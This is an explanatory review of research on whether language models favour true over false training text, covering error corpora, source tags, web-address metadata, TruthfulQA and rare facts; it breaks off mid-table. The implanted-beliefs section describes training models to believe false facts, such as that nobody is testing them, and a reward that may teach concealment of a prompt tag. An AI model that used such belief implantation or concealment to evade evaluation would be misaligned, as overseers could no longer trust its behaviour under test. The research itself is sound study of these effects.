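A program wrote 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, with the working set out step by step. Each problem appears in the corpus with a correct solution and again with a wrong one. In some corpora the wrong solutions contain random errors, and in others they contain coherent errors, which come from one false rule applied to every problem of the same type. One of the false rules multiplies only the first term in a bracket. For the problem 3(2x + 5) − 4x, the solutions could be:

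| Solution | After expanding the bracket | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 6x + 15 − 4x | 2x + 15 |
| Random error (a slip in the last step) | 6x + 15 − 4x | 2x + 11 |
| Coherent error (the false bracket rule) | 6x + 5 − 4x | 2x + 5 |

The pupils who forgot to carry the one in 17 + 15 made a coherent error, because the same mistake predicts their answers to other sums.

Krestnikov trained models from scratch on these corpora. His main experiments used four sizes, from 3.5 million to 86 million parameters, and later ones went up to 3.08 billion. He expected the models to favour correct answers over random errors, because a model can learn correct mathematics as a few rules but has to memorise each random error separately. A false rule should be about as easy to learn as a true one.

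### Why comparing two answers misleads

Researchers usually test such models by comparing the correct answer to each problem with one wrong answer. Pair accuracy is the share of problems on which the correct answer has the lower average loss per token.

Suppose a model has no preference and simply reproduces the frequencies in the corpus, so correct answers get half the probability and wrong answers the other half. If a wrong answer can take several forms and the model cannot predict which will appear, that half has to be divided:

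| Possible wrong answers | Probability of the correct answer | Probability of each wrong answer | Correct answer's share against one wrong answer | Correct answer's share against all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 67% | 50% |
| 10 | 50% | 5% | 91% | 50% |

When there are two or more possible wrong answers, the correct answer ranks above each of them, so pair accuracy is 100%. However, the probability the model assigns to the correct answer exactly equals that answer's share of the corpus.

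Krestnikov's solution is to list every wrong answer that the error-writing program could have produced and add up their probabilities:

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + Σ P(wrong)]

A model that reproduces the frequencies scores 50% on this measure, no matter how many forms the errors can take. The method requires a complete list of possible errors, which is available for computer-generated mathematics but not for most text.

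### Random errors and false rules

The table gives averages over four training runs. With random errors, each problem had 12 possible wrong solutions on average.

| Parameters | Random errors: pair accuracy | Random errors: summed share | Coherent errors: summed share | Coherent errors: share for solutions of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% | 48.3% |
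| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% | 49.3% |

When the errors in the wrong solutions are random, the 86-million-parameter model assigns 59.0% of the probability to the correct solution. This is 9 points above chance, compared with 37 points for pair accuracy. The result is similar (59.4%) on another corpus in which each problem appears with either a correct or a wrong solution, but not both. Correct mathematics therefore has only a small advantage, and sampling from the listed solutions according to their probabilities would still produce a wrong one about two times in five.

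The smaller models can have low shares without favouring errors, because they spread some probability over solutions that never occurred in training, and the sum counts all of it against the correct answer. Krestnikov measured this effect by training models on a related corpus without errors. The correct solution got 99.7% at 86 million parameters but only 64.1% at 3.5 million. The smaller models could therefore slightly favour correct answers without this being visible in their shares.

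Krestnikov found no preference for the correct solution over coherent errors at any model size. The shares favoring the correct solution were slightly below 50%, mainly because the wrong solutions were a little shorter, and shorter strings tend to get more probability. When he compared only solutions of equal length, the share at 86 million parameters was 49.3%.

### A withdrawn explanation

The first version of the paper attributed the advantage of correct answers to compression. A model that predicts text well can also compress it, and a few rules take less space than thousands of unrelated errors. If this explained the results, a false system should lose more probability the longer its shortest description is. Both of Krestnikov's tests seemed to confirm this prediction until he summed over all the possible wrong answers.

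In one test, he used several false rules for each type of problem and picked one at random each time. In the smallest models, pair accuracy rose from 47% with one false rule to 79% with two and 90% with ten, because the models divided their probability among more wrong answers. The summed share stayed at 48% when he went from one rule to two, and fell to 39% with ten.

The other test used a single false rule that could be made longer. The rule adds a number from a fixed table to the first product in a calculation, and the first factor determines which number is added. Krestnikov used tables with 1, 4, 16 and 64 entries. At 86 million parameters, the correct solution's share against the one wrong solution in the corpus rose from 55.6% with the shortest table to 71.8% with the longest. Against every wrong solution that the table could produce, it fell from 55.6% to 51.3%. The models had not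 fully learned the longer tables, so they also assigned probability to the other entries.

This test also produced an exception to the main finding. A table with one entry always adds the same number, which makes it a coherent false rule with only one possible wrong answer. The correct solution still got more than half the probability at every model size, including 62.6% in the smallest models. Krestnikov points out that this rule corrupts only the first multiplication and leaves the rest of the working correct, but he has not tested whether this is the reason. The experiments don't explain which false rules are exceptions.

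He now withdraws the claims that longer false systems lose more, that coherent errors beat correct answers, and that the advantage over random errors appears in models of every size. Compression still motivates his experiments, but he no longer presents it as a mechanism that they demonstrate.

### Errors that a model can predict

A later experiment kept the same list of possible wrong answers, about 17 or 18 per problem, and changed only how the corpus chose one of them. In one corpus the choice was random. In another, the last digit of one number in the problem determined it, so a model could learn to predict which wrong answer would appear. Krestnikov tested the models on new problems. With 474 million parameters, they gave the correct answer these shares, counting only solutions of equal length:

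| What determined the wrong answer | Share of the correct answer |
|---|---|
| Chance | 54.9% |
| A calculation with all the numbers, which no model learned | 54.8% |
| The last digits of three numbers | 48.8% |
| The last digits of two numbers | 49.2% |
| The last digit of one number | 43.4% |

The correct answer had an advantage when errors were chosen at random, but lost it when the last digit of one number made the choice of error predictable. This difference appeared in all five models, which ranged from 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, although the three largest had only two training runs for each corpus.

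In a direct comparison with the wrong answer that the last digit selects, the correct answer got about 64%, so its overall share of 43.4% does not necessarily mean that the models had adopted the false system. Combining the figures gives roughly 43% for the correct answer, 24% for that wrong answer, and 32% for all the others. A model that had fully learned the false system would give the others a share close to zero, so the models may just have been less sure of the correct arithmetic. Krestnikov cannot tell whether this is what happened, because he kept only the ratios between probabilities and had deleted the models. The corpora also contained different problems, so one may have been harder to learn from.

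The model's design may matter too. The models in the table use the recent Qwen3 design. An older GPT-2 model of similar size (413 million parameters) got 51.2% against random errors, barely above chance. GPT-2 models with 86 million parameters, the size that had reached 59.0% on training problems, got only 45.5% on new ones. Part of this gap comes from probability the models put on solutions that never occurred, but the gap still means that the advantage for correct answers is not yet a general result.

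### Making the errors more common

Krestnikov also varied the proportion of correct solutions. For coherent errors, he used the smallest models and measured pair accuracy, which is fair here because there is only one possible wrong answer.

| Correct / wrong solutions in the corpus | Problems on which the wrong solution was preferred |
|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 53% |
| 40 / 60 | 72% |
| 30 / 70 | 85% |
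| 20 / 80 | 90% |

These percentages are shares of problems, so 72% does not mean that the model gave the wrong solution a 72% probability. A model that reproduced the frequencies perfectly would prefer the wrong solution on every problem once wrong solutions were in the majority. The actual models were less consistent, but they showed no sign of a general preference for the correct rule when it was outnumbered. Similarly, a model trained on ordinary text could prefer a popular misconception if most writers who mention the subject repeat it in the same form.

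For random errors, Krestnikov added one, two or four wrong solutions for every correct one and trained models with 86 million parameters, two for each corpus:

| Wrong solutions for each correct one | Correct solution's share of the corpus | Correct solution's share of the probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 56.3% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 36.1% |

In this table, the gap between the correct solution's probability and its frequency grows from 6 percentage points to 16. With solutions of equal length it grows less, from 7 points to 11, and Krestnikov concludes only that it doesn't shrink. With four errors for each correct solution, a model sampling from its probabilities would still choose a wrong solution 64% of the time. But that 64% is divided among about eight wrong solutions per problem on average, so the correct one can still be the most likely single answer.

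Frequencies also depend on what people choose to write about. In another of Abreu and colleagues' experiments, each simulated writer knew only 1% or 10% of the facts but wrote mostly about subjects they knew. With enough writers, the model answered almost every question correctly. Accuracy fell as the writers wrote more about subjects they didn't know. If real experts also write more about their own field than other people do, correct answers could outnumber wrong ones in text about that field, even though most people would get them wrong.

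### What the models wrote

Krestnikov also had the models solve 500 new problems by greedy decoding and checked the answers with algebra software. The models with 86 million parameters solved 52.8% after training with random errors and 35.5% after training with coherent errors. The gap was widest for factoring, at 70% versus 38%. No model solved any multi-step arithmetic problem, although the models often ranked a correct solution above a wrong one.

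Models trained with random errors did better at every size, including sizes at which the summed share showed no preference for correct solutions. Splitting probability among wrong answers helps greedy decoding just as it helps pair accuracy, so this result doesn't settle whether a model favours correct solutions. The result still matters to users because they see the answer the model writes, and a corpus with random errors can lead to more correct answers than one with the same number of consistent errors.

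### Swapped names in Wikipedia

To test ordinary prose, Krestnikov took 20,000 paragraphs from Wikipedia and replaced names in half of the training text. In one version, he replaced each name with a random name of the same kind. In the other, he always used the same replacement for a given name, so "France" always became "Japan" and "Paris" always became "Tokyo".

With consistent swaps, models of all four sizes preferred the original paragraph in only 46–49% of pairs, so again they did not favour the truth over a consistent falsehood. With random swaps, they preferred the original in about 70% of pairs. We can infer almost nothing from this figure, because a typical paragraph contained eight names, each with many possible replacements, and a model that reproduced the frequencies would have preferred the original nearly every time.

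The summed share does not solve this problem. Krestnikov tried it on paragraphs with a single name, for which he could list about 2,800 possible replacements. A model with 86 million parameters trained on unaltered Wikipedia text put only 5.6% of the probability on the correct name, because tiny amounts on thousands of wrong names added up. Random errors in natural text therefore remain untested by this method.

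A global swap of names is also unusual among falsehoods because it stays consistent across the corpus. Most real mistakes conflict with something else in the corpus, and another of Krestnikov's experiments suggests that such conflicts matter. He added steps to the problems that checked results from one area of mathematics using another, so that a false rule could conflict with the check. The smallest models then preferred the correct solution in 71% of pairs, compared with 47% without the checks. He did not measure the summed share, so part of this gain may come from probability spread over several wrong answers. If the effect is real, an isolated misconception like the one about knuckles would be harder for a model to unlearn than an error about a capital city.

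### Other studies of conflicting text

No other team appears to have repeated the summed-share measurement, but several recent studies are relevant to parts of it. Abreu and colleagues also found that independent errors are easier to overcome than shared ones, although they fine-tuned an existing model and counted correct answers instead of summing probabilities.

An earlier study of arithmetic, *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data* (2024), found a similar contrast within individual solutions. Fine-tuned models could learn from worked solutions with many isolated errors. They did much worse when an error in one step carried through to all later steps, and failed completely at high rates of such errors. The study's explanation is that an error that carries through affects more of the text and is harder to ignore. Krestnikov's experiments don't test this explanation, which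 differs from his distinction between predictable and unpredictable errors.

Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, further trained existing models on biographies of invented people. For 1,000 of these people, two biographies disagreed on one detail, such as the university they attended. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the prediction became steadily more certain up to about layer 40. After that, it became less certain in the model trained on the conflicting biographies, while it kept becoming more certain in a model trained on consistent ones. This fits the idea that a model can store both versions of a contradiction. Since the people are invented, neither version is true, so the experiment cannot test whether a model favors true versions over false ones.

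Contradictions in training data may be useful. *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge* (2025) examines when a model relies on what it learned in training and when it relies on the text in its prompt. In controlled experiments, models learned to use both sources well when the training text repeated information within documents, contained some factual inconsistency, and covered some facts much more often than others. According to the study, removing duplicates and balancing the data too aggressively could weaken this ability.

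Krestnikov's main corpora, unlike much real text, give a model no sign of which solution comes from a reliable source. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) proposes that true statements in real text tend to occur near other true ones, which would let a model use the accuracy of one sentence to predict the next.

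## Experiments with sources, labels and inserted falsehoods

News articles give this idea some support. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* uses a collection of articles in which annotators labelled every event mentioned. Excluding uncertain cases, 2.09% of the mentions were labelled "false". Two mentions from the same article were both false about twice as often as they would be if false mentions were spread at random. This measure is indirect because the labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so an accurate report that a union called off a strike also counts as "false". Still, a model that could tell reliable writers from unreliable ones would predict both better, and several teams have tested whether models learn to do this.

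### Grouping writers by how truthful they are

*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes the persona hypothesis, which is that a model groups truthful writers into one persona using features they may share, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. The model can then infer from a prompt which persona is writing and continue accordingly, even on a subject that the prompt hasn't touched. The hypothesis offers a general way that a model could separate truth from falsehood. Learning only the habits of each writer wouldn't provide one, because no writer is right about everything.

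Joshi and colleagues first tested Alpaca, a model trained to follow instructions, on the TruthfulQA questions. A probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input, predicted from the question alone whether Alpaca's answer would be truthful. It was right up to about 70% of the time. That is only modestly better than always predicting an untruthful answer, which would be right about 61% of the time because Alpaca answered about 39% of the questions truthfully. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may also have detected false assumptions in the questions.

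They then fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest, which concern unrelated facts. For comparison, they fine-tuned it on false answers and on two sets of ordinary questions. The table gives the percentage of truthful answers, including answers to 83 questions from another test that concern misconceptions.

| Fine-tuning | TruthfulQA, automatic judge | TruthfulQA, human judges | Other misconceptions, human judges |
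|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0 | 31.7 | 54.2 |
| True answers | 74.4 | 58.0 | 59.4 |
| False answers | 9.8 | 6.7 | 30.7 |
| Trivia questions | 24.4 | 15.2 | 45.3 |
| Web search questions | 37.8 | 21.3 | 49.2 |

Practice at answering questions can't explain the improvement, because the ordinary questions didn't raise the score. Part of the improvement may come from the way TruthfulQA is built, since "no" is often the right answer. On the other test, true answers raised the score by only 5 points, well within the margin of error of about 10 points, while false answers lowered it by 23. So the evidence that truthfulness carries over to a different test is weaker than the evidence that untruthfulness does.

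To control what the writers had in common, Joshi and colleagues also trained small models from scratch on equations. Each equation began with the name of an invented author. Every operator had two meanings, one of them randomly chosen as "true". For example, an operator's true meaning might be addition, so that 3 and 2 give 5, and its false meaning subtraction, so that they give 1. Truthful authors used the true meaning 80–100% of the time, and untruthful authors 0–20%.

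Some authors wrote equations with only three of the four operators, and the model had to complete their equations with the fourth. It answered truthfully for authors who had been truthful so far and untruthfully for those who had not. It did this only when the authors who used all four operators fell into truthful and untruthful groups. When each of them was right about a different pair of operators, the model gave untruthful answers even for the most truthful author. Among those who used all four, the author whose answers were most similar to that author's had used the false meaning of the fourth operator.

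Probes could recover both the true answer and the false one from the model's activations just before it answered, whoever the author was. Joshi and colleagues infer that the model computes both and then outputs the one that suits the persona. If large models do the same, fine-tuning only has to change which answer they output. This would fit the paper's finding that fine-tuning Alpaca on true answers to 20% of the TruthfulQA questions improved it as much as fine-tuning on answers to 80%.

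But the true meaning was chosen at random, and the untruthful authors agreed with one another as much as the truthful ones did. The model learned that there were two groups, but nothing in the equations showed which was right. Conspiracy theorists who repeat one another's claims could form a persona just as encyclopedias do. Similarly, Krestnikov's coherent errors were as easy to learn as correct mathematics.

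### Formal style and agreement with other text

A model might favour one group of writers over another because of their style. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B on biographies of 1,000 invented people. Each person had two conflicting versions of a birth date, birthplace, university, degree subject and employer. Five biographies in one style gave one version, and five in another style gave the other. Li and colleagues then compared the probabilities the model gave to short sentences stating each version. The table shows how often the model favoured the version from the style named first.

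| Styles compared | Birth date | Average of the other four details |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper / novel | 80.1% | 59.9% |
| Newspaper / social media | 77.6% | 56.5% |
| Scientific report / novel | 75.5% | 58.4% |
| Scientific report / social media | 76.0% | 55.0% |
| Good spelling / poor spelling | 74.5% | 55.7% |
| Newspaper / scientific report | 48.3% | 50.9% |
| Social media / novel | 52.9% | 49.5% |

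There were only two versions, and they appeared equally often, so this comparison avoids the problem with pair accuracy in Krestnikov's tests. The model favoured newspapers and scientific reports over novels and social media, though much more strongly for birth dates than for anything else. The preference remained when the test sentences imitated a novel, so the model was not just matching the style of the test. In Pythia, another model family, the preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size and reached 77.3% at 6.9 billion parameters.

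Li and colleagues suggest that models learn to favour text with features that tend to accompany agreement with the rest of the corpus. To test this, they began biographies with the names of newspapers they had invented, so that the model could have no prior knowledge of them, and split the newspapers into two groups. For some people, they added biographies in a neutral style, with up to nine supporting one group's version for every one supporting the other's. For the remaining people, the model saw only two conflicting biographies. It came to favour the well-supported group of newspapers for these people too.

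The same method changed the model's preference for newspaper style. The preference disappeared when the newspaper and novel versions had equal support, and the model favoured novels when most of the supporting biographies agreed with the novels.

A model can thus learn which sources to favour, but it learns to favour those that agree with other writers. A doctor who correctly answers whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis may disagree with most writers. The model could still favour the doctor's text, because doctors agree with other writers on nearly everything else. A false press release written in the style of a newspaper would benefit from the same preference.

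### Tags that predict reliable definitions

Experience with a source can also change how much a model learns from that source later. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) replaced the names of 4,000 famous people with random strings, or aliases. Definitions linked the aliases to the names, and each definition began with a tag, another random string.

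In the first stage, Krasheninnikov and colleagues fine-tuned the model on definitions together with questions and answers about the aliases. If the reliable tag linked "xyz" to Cleopatra, the answers fitted her, for instance by giving xyz's occupation as queen. If the unreliable tag linked "abc" to Socrates, the answers did not fit him. In the second stage, the researchers fine-tuned the model on new definitions, some with each tag, and no questions. They then asked it about the new aliases.

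Pythia-2.8B answered questions more accurately about aliases introduced with the reliable tag, a small but statistically significant difference over 20 runs. This is called implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training had changed how the model learned from later text, although nothing in the second stage rewarded this. The effect became noticeable at about 1 billion parameters and also appeared in three other model families.

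Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained probes on the model's activations after the first stage, but could not use them to identify which tag had introduced an alias. The model therefore seems to learn less from the unreliable definitions during training, and probably doesn't recall a definition's source and discount it while answering. One proposed explanation is that learning a reliable definition and learning the matching answers require similar adjustments to the model. Measurements of these adjustments support this, but Krasheninnikov and colleagues do not consider the mechanism settled.

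Another experiment varied how often the tags were right. When each tag was right half the time, the model ignored the tags. When the reliable tag was right 95% of the time and the unreliable one 5%, the model absorbed the reliable tag's false definitions more than the unreliable tag's true ones. A model that learns this way would pick up many of a usually reliable source's mistakes.

When asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did even better on definitions with a tag it had never seen before than on those with the reliable tag. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that it learned to rely on the reliable tag. The first stage may have taught it mainly to discount the unreliable tag. However, when Krasheninnikov and colleagues combined both stages into one, the model did best on definitions with the reliable tag.

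### Web addresses as labels

A web page's address already labels its source. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, researchers at Princeton put each page's site address before its text for the first 90% of training, then left the addresses out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without them.

A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten tests, compared with 55.7% for a standard model. The standard model needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same average. On TruthfulQA, the score rose from 35.2% to 38.5%, but longer standard training also raised it, to 37.8%. The researchers trained only one model for each method, and the test is small, so a difference of three points could be due to chance.

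Addresses made a larger difference when the researchers added them to a prompt. On a test of common-sense questions, without worked examples, the model trained with addresses scored 54.7% when the prompt contained no address. It scored 60.9% with the address of Fact Monster, a trivia site, and 53.6% with that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts.

The researchers also made up a suitable address for each of the ten tests, such as one containing the words "fact quiz master", and the average rose from 56.7% to 57.2%. The model could not have learned the reputation of sites that don't exist, so it must have responded to the words in the address. A site that publishes false claims could choose the same words.

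The final phase without addresses was necessary. A model that saw addresses throughout training scored 28.8% on a set of difficult science questions when the prompt contained no address, compared with 42.7% for the standard model. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* found a similar drop in performance with short prompts and attributes it to models being worse at inferring the kind of text. This weakness disappeared with longer prompts.

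### Implanted beliefs

Some researchers insert falsehoods into training text. In synthetic document fine-tuning, a language model writes many news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat a false statement as true, and the researchers fine-tune another model on them. Safety researchers use the method to see how a model behaves when it believes, for example, that nobody is testing it. "Believes" here means only that the model answers and acts as if the statement were true.

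Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, trained 25 models, each on 10,000 documents about a single false fact. They measured how deep the beliefs went by following a 2025 study by Slocum and others, in which a belief is deep if the model uses it in related tasks, keeps it when someone challenges it, and represents it internally like its other knowledge. According to Sutradhar and Roger, Slocum and others compared several ways of implanting beliefs, and only synthetic document fine-tuning met all three criteria.

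The training also damaged the models' judgment about other things, mainly by making them more likely to accept things that don't exist. Sutradhar and Roger asked whether invented things, such as a mineral called orrenite, were real or fictional. The original model, Qwen3-8B, gave "real" an average probability of 0.8%, while the models that had each been trained on one false fact gave it an average of 34%. For famous fictional things such as Hogwarts, the probability rose only from 0.2% to 6.3%. The trained models remained about as sure as before that real things were real.

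### False facts under a tag

Training a new model for every false fact is slow, so Sutradhar and Roger tried to train one model that would treat any fact placed in a tag in its prompt as true. Their main training set covered 1,025 facts, with about 500 documents for each. The false ones ranged from absurd claims, such as light traveling more slowly than sound, to errors that only an expert would notice. Each document followed a tag containing its fact, and they computed the loss only on the document, not on the tag.

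Documents made up 94% of the 526,740 training examples. Some of them had true facts in their tags, so that the tag would not become a sign of falsehood. The other 6% were mostly ordinary instructions with the original model's own answers. These had no tag, an empty tag or a tag with an irrelevant fact.

Sutradhar and Roger then filled the tag with false facts that the model had never trained on. They counted the answers that used the inserted fact without mentioning the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the share of such answers was 9% for the original model, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000.

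They also tested three learning rates, which set how much each training step changes the model. With the false fact in the tag, belief reached the same level within 64 steps at all three rates. Without the tag, belief stayed at its original level at the lowest rate, but the model came to believe the false facts at rates two and four times as high.

The ordinary instructions also mattered. When Sutradhar and Roger trained on documents alone, the false facts leaked into answers without a tag at every learning rate. The leakage score rose from 0.56 at the lowest rate to 0.77 at the highest.

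The label was the same in all these runs, and it always stated the document's fact correctly. Some models applied the claims only when the label was present, while others learned them as general knowledge. The loss on the labelled documents does little to favour either outcome, because a model that applies the claims everywhere predicts those documents just as well. Only text without the label can penalise that model. A label may therefore fail to confine a falsehood to labelled documents unless other training text shows how to answer when the label is absent.

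Belief in the tagged facts was shallower than belief from training on a single fact. When a user objected twice, the tag-trained model still held to the false fact 47% of the time, compared with under 1% for the original model and a higher rate for models trained on one fact each. Sutradhar and Roger trained it further with a reward for using the fact without mentioning the tag, which raised the figure to 55%. They warn that this reward may have taught the model to stop mentioning the tag without changing its belief in the fact.

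A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, acted on the tagged facts about 90% of the time, but in at most 20% of cases it did so without attributing them to the prompt. It was mostly following the tag as an instruction. Sutradhar and Roger expect beliefs to be harder to implant in more capable models, which know more and are better at noticing contradictions.

### Claims marked as false

Random tags and web addresses mark the source of a claim, but some documents explicitly call a claim false. Joshi and colleagues mention that a model might also learn to distinguish true statements from false ones by training on fact-checking sites, though they did not test this.

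Krasheninnikov and colleagues tried a simple version with their aliases, replacing the two random tags with "is" and "is not". They fine-tuned a model on definitions such as "xyz is Cleopatra" and "abc is not Socrates". When asked directly who an alias was, the model was more likely to give the name after "is" than after "is not". But it was no more likely to give other details about the person, such as the country where they lived. The denial may have stopped the model from giving the name but not from associating the alias with the person's life. This was a side experiment reported without figures, so it is weak evidence.

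Next-token training gives a reason to expect such difficulties. In "The capital of Australia is Sydney, but this is false", the correction comes after "Sydney", so it can't change the loss on that word. A warning before the claim, such as "It is a myth that", can affect how the model predicts it.

The position of the source name also mattered in Li and colleagues' experiments. The model's internal representations separated the two groups of newspapers when the newspaper's name came at the start of each biography, but not when it came at the end.

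### From fine-tuning to pretraining

Only the experiments with web addresses trained models of more than a billion parameters from scratch on ordinary web text, and they measured test scores, not whether a model repeats false claims. Joshi and colleagues also trained their arithmetic models from scratch, as Krasheninnikov and colleagues did with a small model that showed a weak effect of the tags, but both groups used artificial data. The other experiments fine-tuned models already pretrained on a large part of the web. Li and colleagues point out that they could not test their explanation by changing the pretraining data, so they can show that fine-tuning reverses a preference for newspapers, but not how that preference arose.

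Fine-tuning also repeats claims far more often than most web text does. Li and colleagues trained their model on each biography five times, and the main tag experiment repeated the definitions 10 or 20 times. In pretraining, a false claim might appear in only a few of billions of documents. None of these experiments shows how many such documents would lead a model to repeat the claim.

Real sources are harder to judge than a tag that is always right. A physicist may be reliable on optics and careless about nutrition, and a single website can host both a medical reference work and a forum. A model that recognises who is writing would still have to learn how reliable that writer is on each subject.

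## How trained models answer where people are often wrong

When Lin and colleagues asked GPT-3, a large OpenAI model from 2020, "What happens if you crack your knuckles a lot?", it answered that you may develop arthritis. They call this an imitative falsehood, a false answer that is likely in the training text because people often write it. GPT-3 also gave 14812 as the product of 1241 and 123, which is 152643. That error needs another explanation, since hardly anyone writes 14812 as the answer. A model that predicts text better should get more products right, but it should also repeat popular misconceptions more often.

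### TruthfulQA and the models of 2021

Lin and colleagues built TruthfulQA to test for imitative falsehoods. They wrote questions that some people would answer wrongly, tried them on the largest GPT-3, and dropped those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then used what they had learned to write 380 more, without trying them out first. Because more than half of the questions were selected for being hard for GPT-3, GPT-3's score doesn't show how often it made false statements in ordinary use.

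In TruthfulQA, the researchers marked the models' answers themselves, using reference answers and a source for each question. They counted an answer as true if it asserted nothing false, so "No comment" passed. They therefore also recorded whether each answer was informative.

| | True | True and informative | False and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human participant | 94% | 87% | 6% |
| Best model | 58% | 21% | 42% |

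The best model was the largest GPT-3, with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers. The comparison favours the human participant, who could search the web while the model could not.

Within each family of models, the larger ones generally did worse. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 replied that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. Small models thus got some of their points from answers that were true but not very useful. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, which left no room for evasive answers, and no model did significantly better than guessing on that version.

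The odd phrasing of some questions could also have misled the models. To test this, Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to make ordinary trivia of the same form, and larger models did better on these questions. Rewording the original questions barely changed the scores. The GPT-Neo/J models also got worse with size, although nobody had used them to select questions. Phrasing is therefore unlikely to explain most of the false answers. The evidence for imitation is still indirect, because these checks do not measure how often each false answer appears in the training text.

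### Higher scores on a weaker test

Later models do much better. In *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) introduced a version of the benchmark that pairs each correct answer with one popular falsehood. They judge that the strongest model they tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to human performance. This doesn't show that larger base models have stopped imitating misconceptions, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been through post-training, in which developers can reward correct answers directly.

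Later models may also have trained on TruthfulQA itself. *BenchMarker* (2026), an audit of multiple-choice tests, found online copies of 47% of the TruthfulQA questions it sampled. If a page lists a question with its correct answer, next-token training rewards that answer, just as it rewards the misconception on pages that repeat it. A high score could therefore result from a few copies of the answers in the training data.

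Evans, Chua and Lin made the new version because models could exploit patterns in the old version's answer options. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, Alex Turner (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could in theory score 79.6% on the old multiple-choice version without seeing the questions, partly by eliminating any option that implied another, since only one could be correct. Scores on the two versions correlate closely, which is some evidence that actual models were not relying mainly on such tricks. But the new version's options also contain patterns that a model could exploit. *Judging by the Cover* reports that 25% of its true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of its false ones, so a model inclined to say "no" gains points without knowing the facts being tested.

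*HalluLens* (2025), a newer collection of hallucination tests, points out that some of the reference answers are wrong or out of date. *Safetywashing* (2024) examines whether truthfulness tests merely track a model's general capability, and notes that accuracy on ordinary factual questions already correlates strongly with general capability.

Several newer tests use questions about facts that most people don't know, such as where a band played its first concert. These questions usually have no popular wrong answer for a model to imitate, so the tests measure false answers that have other causes.

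### Facts with few documents behind them

A model is more likely to answer a question correctly if its training corpus contains more documents about the fact in question. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted these documents with software that recognises names. For the question of which city the poet Dante was born in, they counted a document as relevant if it mentioned both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when there were about ten relevant documents, and more than 55% when there were about 10,000.

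It seems unlikely that models do worse on rare facts simply because those questions are harder, since people who could read the relevant text were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. Kandpal and colleagues also tested directly whether relevant documents affect accuracy. They chose 100 questions from each frequency band, deleted every relevant document, and trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on the rest of the corpus. This model did much worse than one trained on the full corpus on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. The deletion made little difference on rare facts, since neither model could answer many of those questions. The deletions removed about 30% of the corpus and shortened training by as much, which may account for a small part of the drop.

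The count is rough because, in a sample of 300 "relevant" documents, only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained some of it. The method also counts only documents that mention the correct answer. For the question about knuckles, one would also need to know how many documents say that cracking them causes arthritis.

In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) repeated the test on nanochat, a family of small models trained on FineWeb-Edu. They searched the corpus for documents containing each answer and had a language model check whether each document really answered the question. In models with about 2 billion parameters, accuracy was more than twice as high for answers found in 51 or more documents as for those found in 1 to 5. When the search found no supporting document, a 1.9-billion-parameter model got only about 1% of questions right. Models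 with 561 million parameters were no more accurate on answers found in more documents, but they answered fewer than 2% of questions correctly even when the corpus contained the answers.

Models answered much more accurately when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. In one of the 1.9-billion-parameter models, the share of exact matches on questions from Google searches rose from 20% to 47%. Even with the passage, the model did better on answers that appeared often in its training data.

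In 2022, making models larger looked like a poor way to improve their answers about rare facts. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated the trend for BLOOM and estimated that a model would need more than a quintillion parameters, over five million times as many as BLOOM had, to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. Elsewhere they mention a quadrillion. Newer measurements suggest that these estimates were too pessimistic about what models can store, although the newer measurements use different questions.

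### Facts a model has stored but cannot recall

A model may have learned a fact and still answer a question about it wrongly. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They gave each model the passage leading up to a fact, then had it complete the sentence in one task and answer a question about the fact in another. If the model was right more than half the time on either task, they counted the fact as stored. They then asked four questions without the passage, two in each direction. For example, they might ask where Oasis played its first concert and, in the other direction, which band played its first concert at that club. They counted the fact as known only if the model was right more than half the time on all four questions.

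GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them when answering directly. With thinking, meaning that the model writes out reasoning before it answers, the failures fell to 11–12%. The table shows how Gemini 3 Pro did on facts from the most and least visited Wikipedia pages:

| | Most visited fifth | Least visited fifth |
|---|---|---|
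| Stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
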